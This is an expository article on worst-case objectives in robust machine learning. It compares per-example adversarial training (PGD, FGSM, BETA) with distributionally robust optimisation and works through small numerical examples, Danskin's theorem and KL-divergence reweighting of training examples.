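# Worst case per example and worst case over distributions in robust training

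## Where the maximum sits in a robust training objective

Robust training fits a machine-learning model to perform well in bad conditions as well as typical ones. Ordinary training lowers the model's average error over a set of examples, whereas robust training lowers a worst case. A maximisation searches, within stated limits, for the conditions under which the current model performs worst, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to improve its performance under those conditions. Researchers have applied the idea to image classifiers that faint noise can fool, and to trading strategies trained in a simulated market that may differ from the one they meet in use.

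A robust training objective contains a maximum and an average, which can be taken in either order. The per-example worst case, sometimes called the per-sample worst case, takes the maximum loss for each example and then averages over the examples. The distribution-level worst case computes the average loss under each distribution in a set of possible data distributions, then takes the maximum over that set. The two orders generally produce different values and lead to different training procedures.

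### Loss, risk and the training data

A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ (for a neural network, its weights) does on an input x whose correct output is y. The most natural loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training rarely uses it because almost every small change in the weights leaves the number of errors unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. Training usually uses a surrogate loss instead, most often cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Cross-entropy changes smoothly and has no upper limit.

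If examples come from a distribution P, the expected loss, or risk, is E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)]. In practice P is unknown, and we have only n examples and the empirical distribution Pₙ, which puts weight 1/n on each. Empirical risk minimisation minimises the average loss under Pₙ. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write that this method has been very successful at finding classifiers with low risk, but that the resulting models often fail on deliberately altered inputs.

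The standard procedure is minibatch gradient descent. It draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ, moves θ a short step downhill, and repeats many thousands of times. A batch can stand in for the full dataset because the expected value of a random batch's average equals the average over all the data.

### The adversary and its permitted moves

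Worst cases are easiest to state as a game in which the learner picks θ and then an adversary picks the permitted move that makes the loss largest. The adversary's problem for fixed θ is called the inner maximisation.

The adversary in a robust training objective need not represent a real opponent. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call its problem "nature's subproblem", and in their field no one chooses the uncertain quantities to cause harm. For image classifiers the adversary can represent a real attacker, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. The practical meaning of a robust objective therefore depends on which moves the adversary is allowed, and a guarantee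 against those moves doesn't cover others.

For neural networks, the inner maximisation usually cannot be solved exactly. A search finds a high loss, but perhaps not the highest. This loss is a lower bound on the true worst case, so a measured robust loss can make the model look more robust than it is.

### Four objectives in one notation

Let U be an ambiguity set, meaning the set of distributions from which the adversary may choose, and let S be a set of perturbations δ that the adversary may add to an input. For images, S often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than some small ε. The learner minimises one of these quantities over θ:

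| Objective | Quantity | What the adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)] | Nothing |
| Distribution-level worst case | max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] | One distribution Q |
| Per-example worst case | E_P[max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)] | A separate δ for every example |
| Shared-perturbation worst case | max over δ in S of E_P[ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)] | One δ for all examples |

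In training, Pₙ replaces P throughout. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the distribution-level worst case. Its ambiguity set is commonly a neighbourhood of Pₙ with an adjustable radius. At radius zero, the set contains only Pₙ, so the objective reduces to average loss. Adversarial training minimises the per-example worst case over small input perturbations; the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) gives this as the common formulation of recent methods.

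The literature usually calls the shared perturbation a universal perturbation. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) mentions a physical example, a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds the same pattern to every picture. An attacker who uses one doesn't need to know the picture in advance. The shared-perturbation objective is a small DRO problem. Adding δ to every input shifts the whole distribution P by δ, so the maximum over δ is a maximum over shifted copies of P.

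A robust training objective can be worst case per example even when the maximum is written in front of the average. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) writes the ordinary per-example objective this way, with the maximum taken over a whole collection of altered images z₁, …, zₙ, each within ε of its original. This equals the average of n separate maxima, because the choice of z₁ has no effect on any other term. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) goes from the joint form to the separate form in a single step for the same reason. The two forms can differ only when the adversary's choice for one example restricts its choice for another. A shared δ restricts it completely, while a common budget restricts it partly. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) uses such a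 budget, limiting a p-average of the distances that all examples move. As p grows without bound, this limit becomes a separate cap on each example, which gives the per-example attack again.

### Two examples worked through

Suppose the dataset has two examples, A and B, and the adversary may leave an input alone, shift it left or shift it right. For some fixed θ the losses are:

| | Clean | Shift left | Shift right | Worst for this example |
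|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The average loss is 2. An adversary that can only reweight the clean examples, with no limit on the weights, puts all the weight on B and gets 3. If B's weight were capped at 0.75, it would get 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, so the worst-case loss depends on the size of the ambiguity set as well as its kind. One shared shift gives 4 in either direction, since a left shift raises only A's loss and a right shift raises only B's. Separate shifts give (5 + 7)/2 = 6. This is higher than 4 only because the two examples have different worst directions.

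Separate shifts followed by free reweighting give 7, the largest loss in the table, and the average no longer affects the result. Classical robust optimisation uses this criterion to guard against the single worst outcome in a set, and Kuhn and colleagues note that it can be too conservative for practical use. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes a similar distinction for classifiers. It defines the worst-case risk as the highest loss over the entire input space. The per-example quantity searches only near given points, so it is a lower bound on that risk.

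Both shifts give an average loss of 4, but they cause different numbers of errors. Suppose a loss above 2 means a wrong answer. The left shift then causes two errors, and the right shift causes one error with a very high loss. If B's loss under the right shift were 9, the shared adversary would choose that shift and leave A correctly classified. This can happen because cross-entropy has no upper bound, so one image with an enormous loss can dominate the average. Mummadi and colleagues cap the loss during the inner maximisation, as do Shafahi and colleagues. With a cap of 5 in the table, the left shift still gives 4 while the right shift drops to 3, so the adversary picks the shift that causes more errors. Mummadi and colleagues used a cap of −log 0.2, about 1.61, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 0.2.

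### The inequality max E ≤ E max

With the same set S on both sides, the shared worst case can never exceed the per-example one. The proof takes two lines.

1. For any fixed δ′ in S and every example, ℓ(θ; x + δ′, y) ≤ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y).
2. Averaging gives E[ℓ(θ; x + δ′, y)] ≤ E[max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)], and since the right-hand side does not depend on δ′, the inequality also holds for the δ′ that makes the left-hand side largest.

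An adversary that chooses separately for each example could make the same choice every time, so it can raise the loss at least as much as an adversary limited to one choice for all examples. If S also contains the option of doing nothing, the average loss is no greater than either worst-case loss, as in the table, where 2 ≤ 4 ≤ 6.

It follows that adversarial training pushes down an upper bound on the shared worst case, so it should also protect against universal perturbations. It does, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and attacked them with universal perturbations. The ordinarily trained network got 95.2% of clean images right and 9.2% of perturbed ones. Per-example adversarial training with a strong multi-step attack raised accuracy on perturbed images to 86.1% but cut clean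 accuracy to 87.25%. Training directly against a shared perturbation did better on both, with 91.8% on perturbed images and 93.5% on clean ones. This suggests that the per-example model gave up clean accuracy to resist perturbations tailored to each image, which a universal attacker cannot use. The shared version also needed only about twice the computation of ordinary training, because it refines one perturbation from batch to batch instead of solving a new problem for every image.

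Mummadi and colleagues train between the two extremes by splitting each minibatch into groups of s examples and computing one perturbation per group. At s = 1 this is adversarial training. Doubling s never raises the expected worst-case loss, by the same inequality applied within the merged groups, and every value of s gives an upper bound on the worst case for a single perturbation shared by the whole population. The bound is loose for small groups because a perturbation fitted to a few images relies on their peculiarities. Models trained this way lost no more than 5% in accuracy on clean data, while a successful universal attack needed a perturbation three times as large on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and five times as large on street scenes in which the model labels every pixel.

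### Why this does not rank adversarial training against DRO

DRO can be the harsher objective despite max E ≤ E max, because that inequality compares two adversaries with the same moves, and DRO adversaries often have different ones. In the table, free reweighting of clean losses gives 3 and separate shifts give 6. If the shifts are instead so small that they raise each loss by only 0.5, the per-example worst case is 2.5, while reweighting still gives 3. In the original table, a distribution-level adversary that can both shift and reweight reaches 7, above the per-example figure of 6.

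Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, trace the difference to how one builds the ambiguity set. An f-divergence measures how far one distribution's weights differ from another's. A set built from it around Pₙ gives a reweighting adversary, which can change how much existing examples count, and even ignore every easy one, but cannot alter an example or put weight on a point that had none. A set built from the cost of moving probability mass, such as a Wasserstein ball, gives a transport adversary, which creates new examples by moving old ones. A per-example adversary can alter an image but cannot ignore the easy examples, so neither it nor the reweighting adversary is stronger in general. For certain transport sets, the distribution-level and per-example maxima coincide.

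### Origins of the objectives, and the word "distributional"

Both kinds of worst case go back to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. When outcomes are measured as losses instead of payoffs, the rule becomes minimax. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a paper that Wald published in 1939 already defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules. In 1958 Herbert Scarf extended the idea to distributions with the problem of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and who orders the amount of stock that does best under the worst distribution with those two values. Adversarial training came much later and started from a different problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that small worst-case changes to inputs make networks confidently wrong,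 and trained on such inputs. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) stated learning as a min-max problem, and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, identified adversarial training as robust optimisation by alternating minimisation and maximisation. Mądry and colleagues then centred their work on the per-example formula and traced it back to Wald.

Because these lines of work developed separately, "distributional" has no single meaning across them. In DRO, and in the attacks of He and colleagues, the adversary picks one distribution for the whole population. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives each example its own family of distributions, such as the distributions of random noise that some defences add to an input, and takes the worst member of each family before averaging over examples. The maximum is inside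 the expectation over examples, so the loss is a per-example worst case despite its name. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) also places the maximum inside the expectation, where it finds a harmful distribution of perturbed inputs around each natural input. Ordinary adversarial training is a special case of this method.

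## Maximising the loss separately for each example

Adversarial training incorporates the per-example worst case into ordinary minibatch training. Before each weight update, it searches for a perturbation of each input in the batch that raises the loss, then uses the perturbed inputs instead of the originals for the update. Mądry and colleagues established the standard search method, which increases the loss through repeated small changes to the input.

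### The training loop

With a limit of ε on the change to any pixel, one round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images and give each one its own random starting perturbation δ within the limit.
2. Keeping the weights fixed, compute the gradient of each image's loss with respect to that image's pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then clip its total change back to the range from −ε to ε. In symbols, δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y))), where Π is the projection back into the permitted set S.
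4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken K steps.
5. Now hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to θ at the perturbed images, and move θ a short step downhill.

Researchers call the search in steps 2 to 4 projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it tries to increase the loss. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, objects to the name and adds that practitioners use only the signs of the gradient's components.

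The signs come from a simplified version of the inner problem. If the loss were exactly linear near x, with gradient g, a perturbation δ would raise it by g · δ. The increase would be largest if each pixel moved the full distance ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, however small that gradient is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) this way. FGSM takes one full-size step, while PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each, so it can follow a loss that curves.

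For CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. The search can therefore move a pixel by up to 14 levels, almost the full 16-level width of its permitted range. They ran one search per image in each batch and saw no benefit in restarting the search, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used in training.

### Independent searches and the number of passes

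Because the perturbation chosen for one image has no effect on any other image's loss, a batch of 128 images gives 128 separate inner problems, and a graphics processor can work on all of them at once. A single backward pass through the summed loss gives every image its own gradient, since each image appears in only one term of the sum. (Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network by their average and spread over the batch, makes the images interact a little if it stays in training mode during the search.)

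The same independence justifies training on minibatches. If fᵢ(θ) is the maximum loss of example i, the objective is the average of the fᵢ. When each maximum is exact and has a gradient, the gradient of a randomly drawn fᵢ equals the gradient of the whole objective in expectation. This does not hold for a perturbation shared by the whole dataset, because the worst shift for one batch is fitted to that batch. With an inexact search, the minibatch gradient is still an average over examples, but it is the gradient of the losses found by the search rather than of the true maxima.

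An unbiased gradient can still be noisy. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* showed experimentally that adversarial training produces larger gradients with higher variance than ordinary training, which slows the standard optimiser. The paper proposes a method that limits how much each example can contribute to the batch's gradient.

Most of the extra computation is in the search. Each ascent step needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. That is 8 times as much for the CIFAR-10 recipe, and 41 times for the 40-step search that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The steps of one search must run in sequence because each starts where the previous one ended, though different images can be processed in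 parallel. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) also attributes the method's slowness to building adversarial examples for the entire training set at every iteration.

Adversarial training also needs a larger network. A simple boundary may be enough to separate the data points, but separating the whole ε-ball around each point requires a more complicated one. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, though the same networks could learn accurate classifiers from unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, making a PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%.

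### Training on a single step

Replacing PGD with FGSM reduces the computation to about twice that of ordinary training. This can work well for small ε, because the loss is often close to linear within the ball and FGSM then finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

At larger ε, training on FGSM images can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network this way with ε = 8. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images, compared with 90.3% of clean images and 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbed images, and the network had fitted that set without becoming robust in the rest of the ball.

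The collapse can happen partway through training. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy for an FGSM-trained network at its best checkpoint on held-out data and at the end of training. Against a 10-step PGD attack, accuracy fell from 42.64% at the best checkpoint to 1.49% at the end. Against FGSM it was 94% at both points, so tracking only the attack used in training would not have revealed the failure. Early stopping preserved most of the robustness in this experiment. Ten-step PGD training reached 46.74% on the same test but needs about 11 passes per update, compared with two for FGSM.

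FGSM is an extreme case of a more general problem. According to *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, later defences that resisted PGD failed against other attacks with the same perturbation limit. In those cases too, training had lowered the loss at the points that one search method tends to find and left higher losses elsewhere in the ball.

### Danskin's theorem and its misuse

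The weight update in step 5 treats each perturbation as a constant, even though changing θ would also change which perturbation is worst. A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s gives the conditions under which this is valid.

Take one example, write g(θ, δ) for its loss under perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ in S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. Let S*(θ) be the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. Then, as θ starts to move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

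φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ).

If δ* is the only maximiser at θ, then φ has an ordinary gradient there, equal to ∇_θ g(θ, δ*). This gradient doesn't depend on how δ* moves as θ changes, because a small move away from a maximum has no first-order effect on the loss. Applying this to every example gives the formula in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), in which the gradient of the summed maxima is the sum of the gradients at the individual maximisers.

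Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an appendix corollary, which states that the negative gradient at *any* maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, showing that a step along the negative gradient computed at an optimal adversarial example can raise the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

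Cevher, who co-wrote the paper, teaches the point with the function φ(θ) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of θδ, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update makes θ negative and |θ| increases. The corollary's proof correctly shows that φ increases along the gradient, but it does not follow that φ decreases in the opposite direction, because at a kink a function can increase in both directions.

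At θ = 0, |θ| is already at its minimum, so no direction could have lowered it. An example with two weights shows that a gradient step at one maximising δ can raise the worst case even when another direction would lower it. Let the weights be u and v, and let the loss be 1 + u + 2δv, again with δ in [−1, 1]. The worst case is 1 + u + 2|v|. At u = v = 0 it equals 1, and every δ attains it. With δ = 1 the gradient is (1, 2), and a descent step of size 0.1 leads to u = −0.1 and v = −0.2. The loss at δ = 1 drops to 0.5, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to 1.3. Lowering u alone would have reduced the worst case, but a gradient step at either endpoint, δ = 1 or δ = −1, also changes v.

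Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), finds several adversarial examples for the same input and combines their gradients. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method chooses the weights of the combination by solving a small optimisation problem, to approximate the steepest descent direction for the maximum loss. In the two-parameter example, equal weights on (1, 2) and (1, −2) give (1, 0), so a descent step lowers u and leaves v unchanged.

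Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near ties are not. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* reports measurements in which searches from different random starts end at clearly separate perturbations with almost the same loss. If v is 0.01 instead of 0 in the example, δ = 1 is the only maximiser and its gradient gives a true descent direction. A step of size 0.1 still raises the worst case from 1.02 to 1.28, because it moves v past the kink.

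The failure seems to do little harm in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily throughout training, and Cevher remarks that the lack of descent doesn't appear to matter. According to the abstract of *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD early in training on networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. PGD did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units, and the paper says current theory cannot explain why.

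The two-parameter example suggests part of an answer. After the bad step, the next search picks δ = −1, whose gradient is (1, −2). The update brings v back to 0 and lowers u again, to −0.2. Over the two steps, the worst-case loss goes from 1 to 1.3 to 0.8. The updates cycle in v but make progress in u. A doctoral thesis, *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning*, sets Danskin's theorem aside and explains the method's success as a form of data augmentation.

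Real networks also violate the theorem's other conditions. ReLU units have a kink at zero, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argued that in practice training will never land exactly on such a point. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows for kinks but still needs at least one optimal perturbation. With a suboptimal perturbation, the computed gradient can be zero, which stops training even though the worst-case loss could still be reduced. PGD usually finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set S′, so the update makes progress against an adversary confined to S′. This describes the algorithm reasonably well, but that adversary is weaker than the one in the objective. *Towards a constructive framework for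 control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers, but these must still come close to the global maximum, which PGD cannot guarantee.

### How hard the exact maximum is

For a linear model that computes x · β, the inner problem has an exact solution if the loss is convex in x · β. Changing each pixel by at most ε can shift x · β up or down by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of β. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at those ends. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the general form of this result, which covers other ways of measuring the perturbation.

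Maximising the loss is much harder for ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which units were active, the network would be linear and the problem easy. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the obvious exact method, which tries every combination of active and inactive units and solves the resulting linear problem for each. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Deciding whether such a network has a given property, such as robustness, is NP-complete. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) extends this result to the inner maximisation. When the adversary can change each input coordinate within its own range, there are weights for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in polynomial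 time unless P = NP. The same paper avoids the problem by penalising distance from the original input, which can make the inner problem concave for smooth losses.

NP-hardness describes the hardest networks, not typical ones, so exact verification is still possible in some cases. The Reluplex algorithm postpones the case-splitting and can often show that a unit has only one possible state, which removes many combinations. It verified properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. However, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one example on a network with 300 neurons and only five inputs. Adversarial training has to search for a harmful perturbation again for every image in every update. At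 one hour per image, a single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take more than five years on one machine.

Training therefore relies on PGD, and the evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

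A longer search finds more harmful perturbations. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. Each figure is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because PGD may fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists. An exact verifier can determine whether one exists. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and when a network is not robust it produces a misclassified image as a counterexample.

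### A higher loss is not always an error

Even an exact solution of the inner problem may fail to find an error, because the search maximises cross-entropy and not the number of wrong answers. Cevher gives an example with four classes. The image shows a dog, and the adversary can produce either of two outputs:

| | Dog | Cat | Frog | Clown | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
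| Perturbation 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | Cat (wrong) | 0.71 |
| Perturbation 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Dog (right) | 1.35 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the adversary chooses perturbation 2 and misses the error. Capping the loss, as in training against shared perturbations, would not help, since both values are below 1.61.

This can happen only when the cross-entropy loss is between log 2 and log C, where C is the number of classes. If the loss is below log 2, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is right. If the loss is above log C, the correct class has a probability below 1/C, so some other class must have a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. The two limits coincide when there are only two classes, and the problem disappears. With ten classes the limits are 0.69 and 2.30, and for any loss in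 between, whether the prediction is right depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

Robey and colleagues consider it a basic flaw in adversarial training that the adversary maximises a surrogate lying above the error rate, because raising the surrogate may leave the errors unchanged. The learner can safely minimise the same surrogate, since lowering it pushes the error rate down. They therefore give the two players different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. For each wrong class j, the adversary maximises the margin f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ), the amount by which the network's score for class j exceeds its score for the correct class y. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin over all wrong classes. If that margin is positive, the network makes an error, and if the true maximum is zero or less, no permitted perturbation causes one.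 The learner minimises cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation, as before.

This reformulation is exact, but each margin is still a non-concave function of δ, and the guarantee holds only if its exact maximum is found. The method, called BETA (best targeted attack), also runs one search per wrong class. With ten classes, it runs nine searches per image, so 10-step training needs about 91 passes per update, compared with 11 for PGD.

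Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training method | Clean, best / last | 10-step PGD, best / last | APGD, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 / 83.21 | 46.74 / 39.90 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
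| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.67 / 45.39 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.96 / 48.67 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA and PGD are equally robust to APGD, and BETA is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. They differ more at the end of training, when the PGD-trained network has lost almost seven points of accuracy against the PGD attack and the BETA-trained one has lost hardly any. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong surrogate causes robust overfitting, the rise in worst-case test error late in training. The results are consistent with that, but they don't isolate the surrogate as the cause, and BETA used several times as much computation. Differences of a point or two also deserve little weight, because the PGD-trained network's final accuracy is higher under APGD than under plain PGD, even though APGD is supposed to be the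 stronger attack.

When used to attack trained models, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, the standard test suite, on nine leading robust classifiers. BETA used 30 steps and one start, while AutoAttack combines four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. A targeted version of APGD with the same 30 steps matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine classifiers.

### Choosing a distribution of perturbations for each example

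Letting the adversary choose a distribution p of perturbations for each example, and training on the expected loss under p, does not by itself change the objective. The idea seems natural because a single search can miss much of the ball. But the expected loss is an average of the losses at individual perturbations, weighted by p, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The adversary therefore does best by putting all the probability on one worst perturbation, which gives the ordinary per-example worst case. Example A from the previous section has a loss of 1 if left alone, 5 if shifted left and 1 if shifted right. An even mixture of the two shifts gives an expected loss of 3, and no mixture gives more than 5.

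*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* therefore adds a reward for spreading the distribution p over more perturbations. The adversary maximises E_p[ℓ] + λH(p), where the entropy H(p) measures how widely p is spread and λ sets the size of the reward. If the adversary may use any distribution, the best one gives each perturbation a probability proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). In example A, the left shift gets 96% of the probability when λ = 1 and 58% when λ = 4. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training, and for very large λ it becomes training on uniform random noise.

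The entropy term also removes the ties that cause trouble with Danskin's theorem. Entropy is strictly concave, so when p can be any distribution, there is only one best p and the worst-case objective has an ordinary gradient. In the two-parameter example at u = v = 0, all perturbations have the same loss, so the best p is uniform over [−1, 1]. The average gradient under this p is (1, 0), the same descent direction that DDi finds by combining gradients.

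Searching over all distributions is impractical for images, so the paper uses a restricted family. Each pixel's change is ε · tanh(z), where z is Gaussian noise whose mean and spread the adversary adjusts by gradient ascent, and the tanh keeps the change within ε. The best distribution in such a family need not be unique. Estimating each gradient takes k random samples, which makes training about k times slower than with PGD. To speed this up, another version trains a second network to output the distribution directly from the image. Over 100 test images, perturbations drawn from the learned distributions were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts, and the two methods were about equally effective as attacks.

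## Reweighting the training examples towards high losses

Suppose the current model has losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ on n training examples. A reweighting adversary picks non-negative weights q₁, …, qₙ that sum to 1, and the learner's objective becomes the weighted loss Σ qᵢℓᵢ instead of the plain average. A bound on an f-divergence limits how far the weights can move from 1/n.

### The permitted weights

Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of the weights q from the empirical distribution Pₙ is

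D_f(q ‖ Pₙ) = (1/n) Σ f(nqᵢ),

where nqᵢ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies example i's original weight. The KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t − t + 1, and the sum then simplifies to Σ qᵢ log(nqᵢ). The χ² divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)². The ambiguity set is a ball containing every q with D_f(q ‖ Pₙ) ≤ r. Putting all the weight on one example gives a KL divergence of log n, which is about 10.8 for 50,000 examples, so a KL ball with a larger radius than that imposes no limit at all.

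KL and χ² are infinite for any distribution that puts weight where there is no data, which keeps the adversary on the training examples. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in weight, stays finite for such distributions. Kuhn and colleagues note that DRO papers therefore often add a separate rule confining the adversary to the data.

For the χ² ball, as long as no weight reaches zero, the worst case equals the mean loss plus √(r · Var), where Var is the variance of the losses. Examples A and B from the opening section have clean losses of 1 and 3, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. With r = 0.25, the worst case is 2.5, with weights of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. Minimising the worst case favours models whose losses are similar across examples as well as low on average.

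### Exponential weights under a KL penalty

Instead of confining the adversary to a ball, one can charge it a price λ per unit of divergence. Under KL, it then maximises Σ qᵢℓᵢ − λ KL(q ‖ Pₙ). This problem has an exact solution:

1. Let Z = E[exp(ℓ/λ)], the average of exp(ℓᵢ/λ) over the data, and define the candidate weights q*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ)/(nZ), which sum to 1.
2. Rearranging gives ℓᵢ = λ log Z + λ log(nq*ᵢ). Substituting this into the adversary's objective turns it into λ log Z − λ KL(q ‖ q*).
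3. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is q = q*, and the maximum is λ log Z.

The penalised worst case is therefore the log-sum-exp objective, λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], and each example's weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). The entropy reward in the previous section gave the same formula, but for weights over perturbations of one image rather than over examples. The same weighting of examples also appears in language-model training on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

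For the losses 1 and 3, the price has this effect:

| λ | Weight on loss 1 | Weight on loss 3 | Weighted loss | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.10 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 2.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | nearly 0 | nearly 1 | 3.00 | 2.93 |

The objective is lower than the weighted loss because it subtracts the penalty. As λ grows, the objective approaches the average loss. For large λ it is roughly that average plus Var/(2λ), which gives the 2.05 in the first row. As λ shrinks, the objective approaches the maximum loss, and it is never more than λ log n below that maximum. With a million examples that gap can be nearly 14λ, so a larger dataset may need a smaller λ to get equally close.

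With cross-entropy loss and λ = 1, an example's weight is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. An example whose label gets a probability of 0.001 counts a thousand times as much as one whose label gets a probability of 1.

### From the penalty back to the ball

For a ball of fixed radius r, the weights have the same exponential form, but r determines λ. Duality replaces the search over n weights with a search over two numbers, the price λ and a level τ that makes the weights sum to 1:

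max over q in the ball of Σ qᵢℓᵢ = min over τ and λ ≥ 0 of τ + λr + (1/n) Σ λ f*((ℓᵢ − τ)/λ).

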